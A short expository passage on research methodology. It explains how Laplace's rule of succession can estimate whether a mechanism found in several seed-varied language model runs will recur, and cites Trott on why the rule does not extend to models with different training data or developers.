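Confidence in a prediction about the next model should depend on how that model relates to those already studied. If the models differ only in their random seeds, the probability that a mechanism found in all k runs will appear in the next one can be estimated with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that every possible frequency is equally likely before any runs are examined, and it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 2/3 after one run and 10/11 after nine. It does not apply to a model with different training data or from another developer, because it also assumes that all the models come from one population. Trott points out that nobody has defined such a population for language models, and that the available models exist because of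 particular research and commercial interests.
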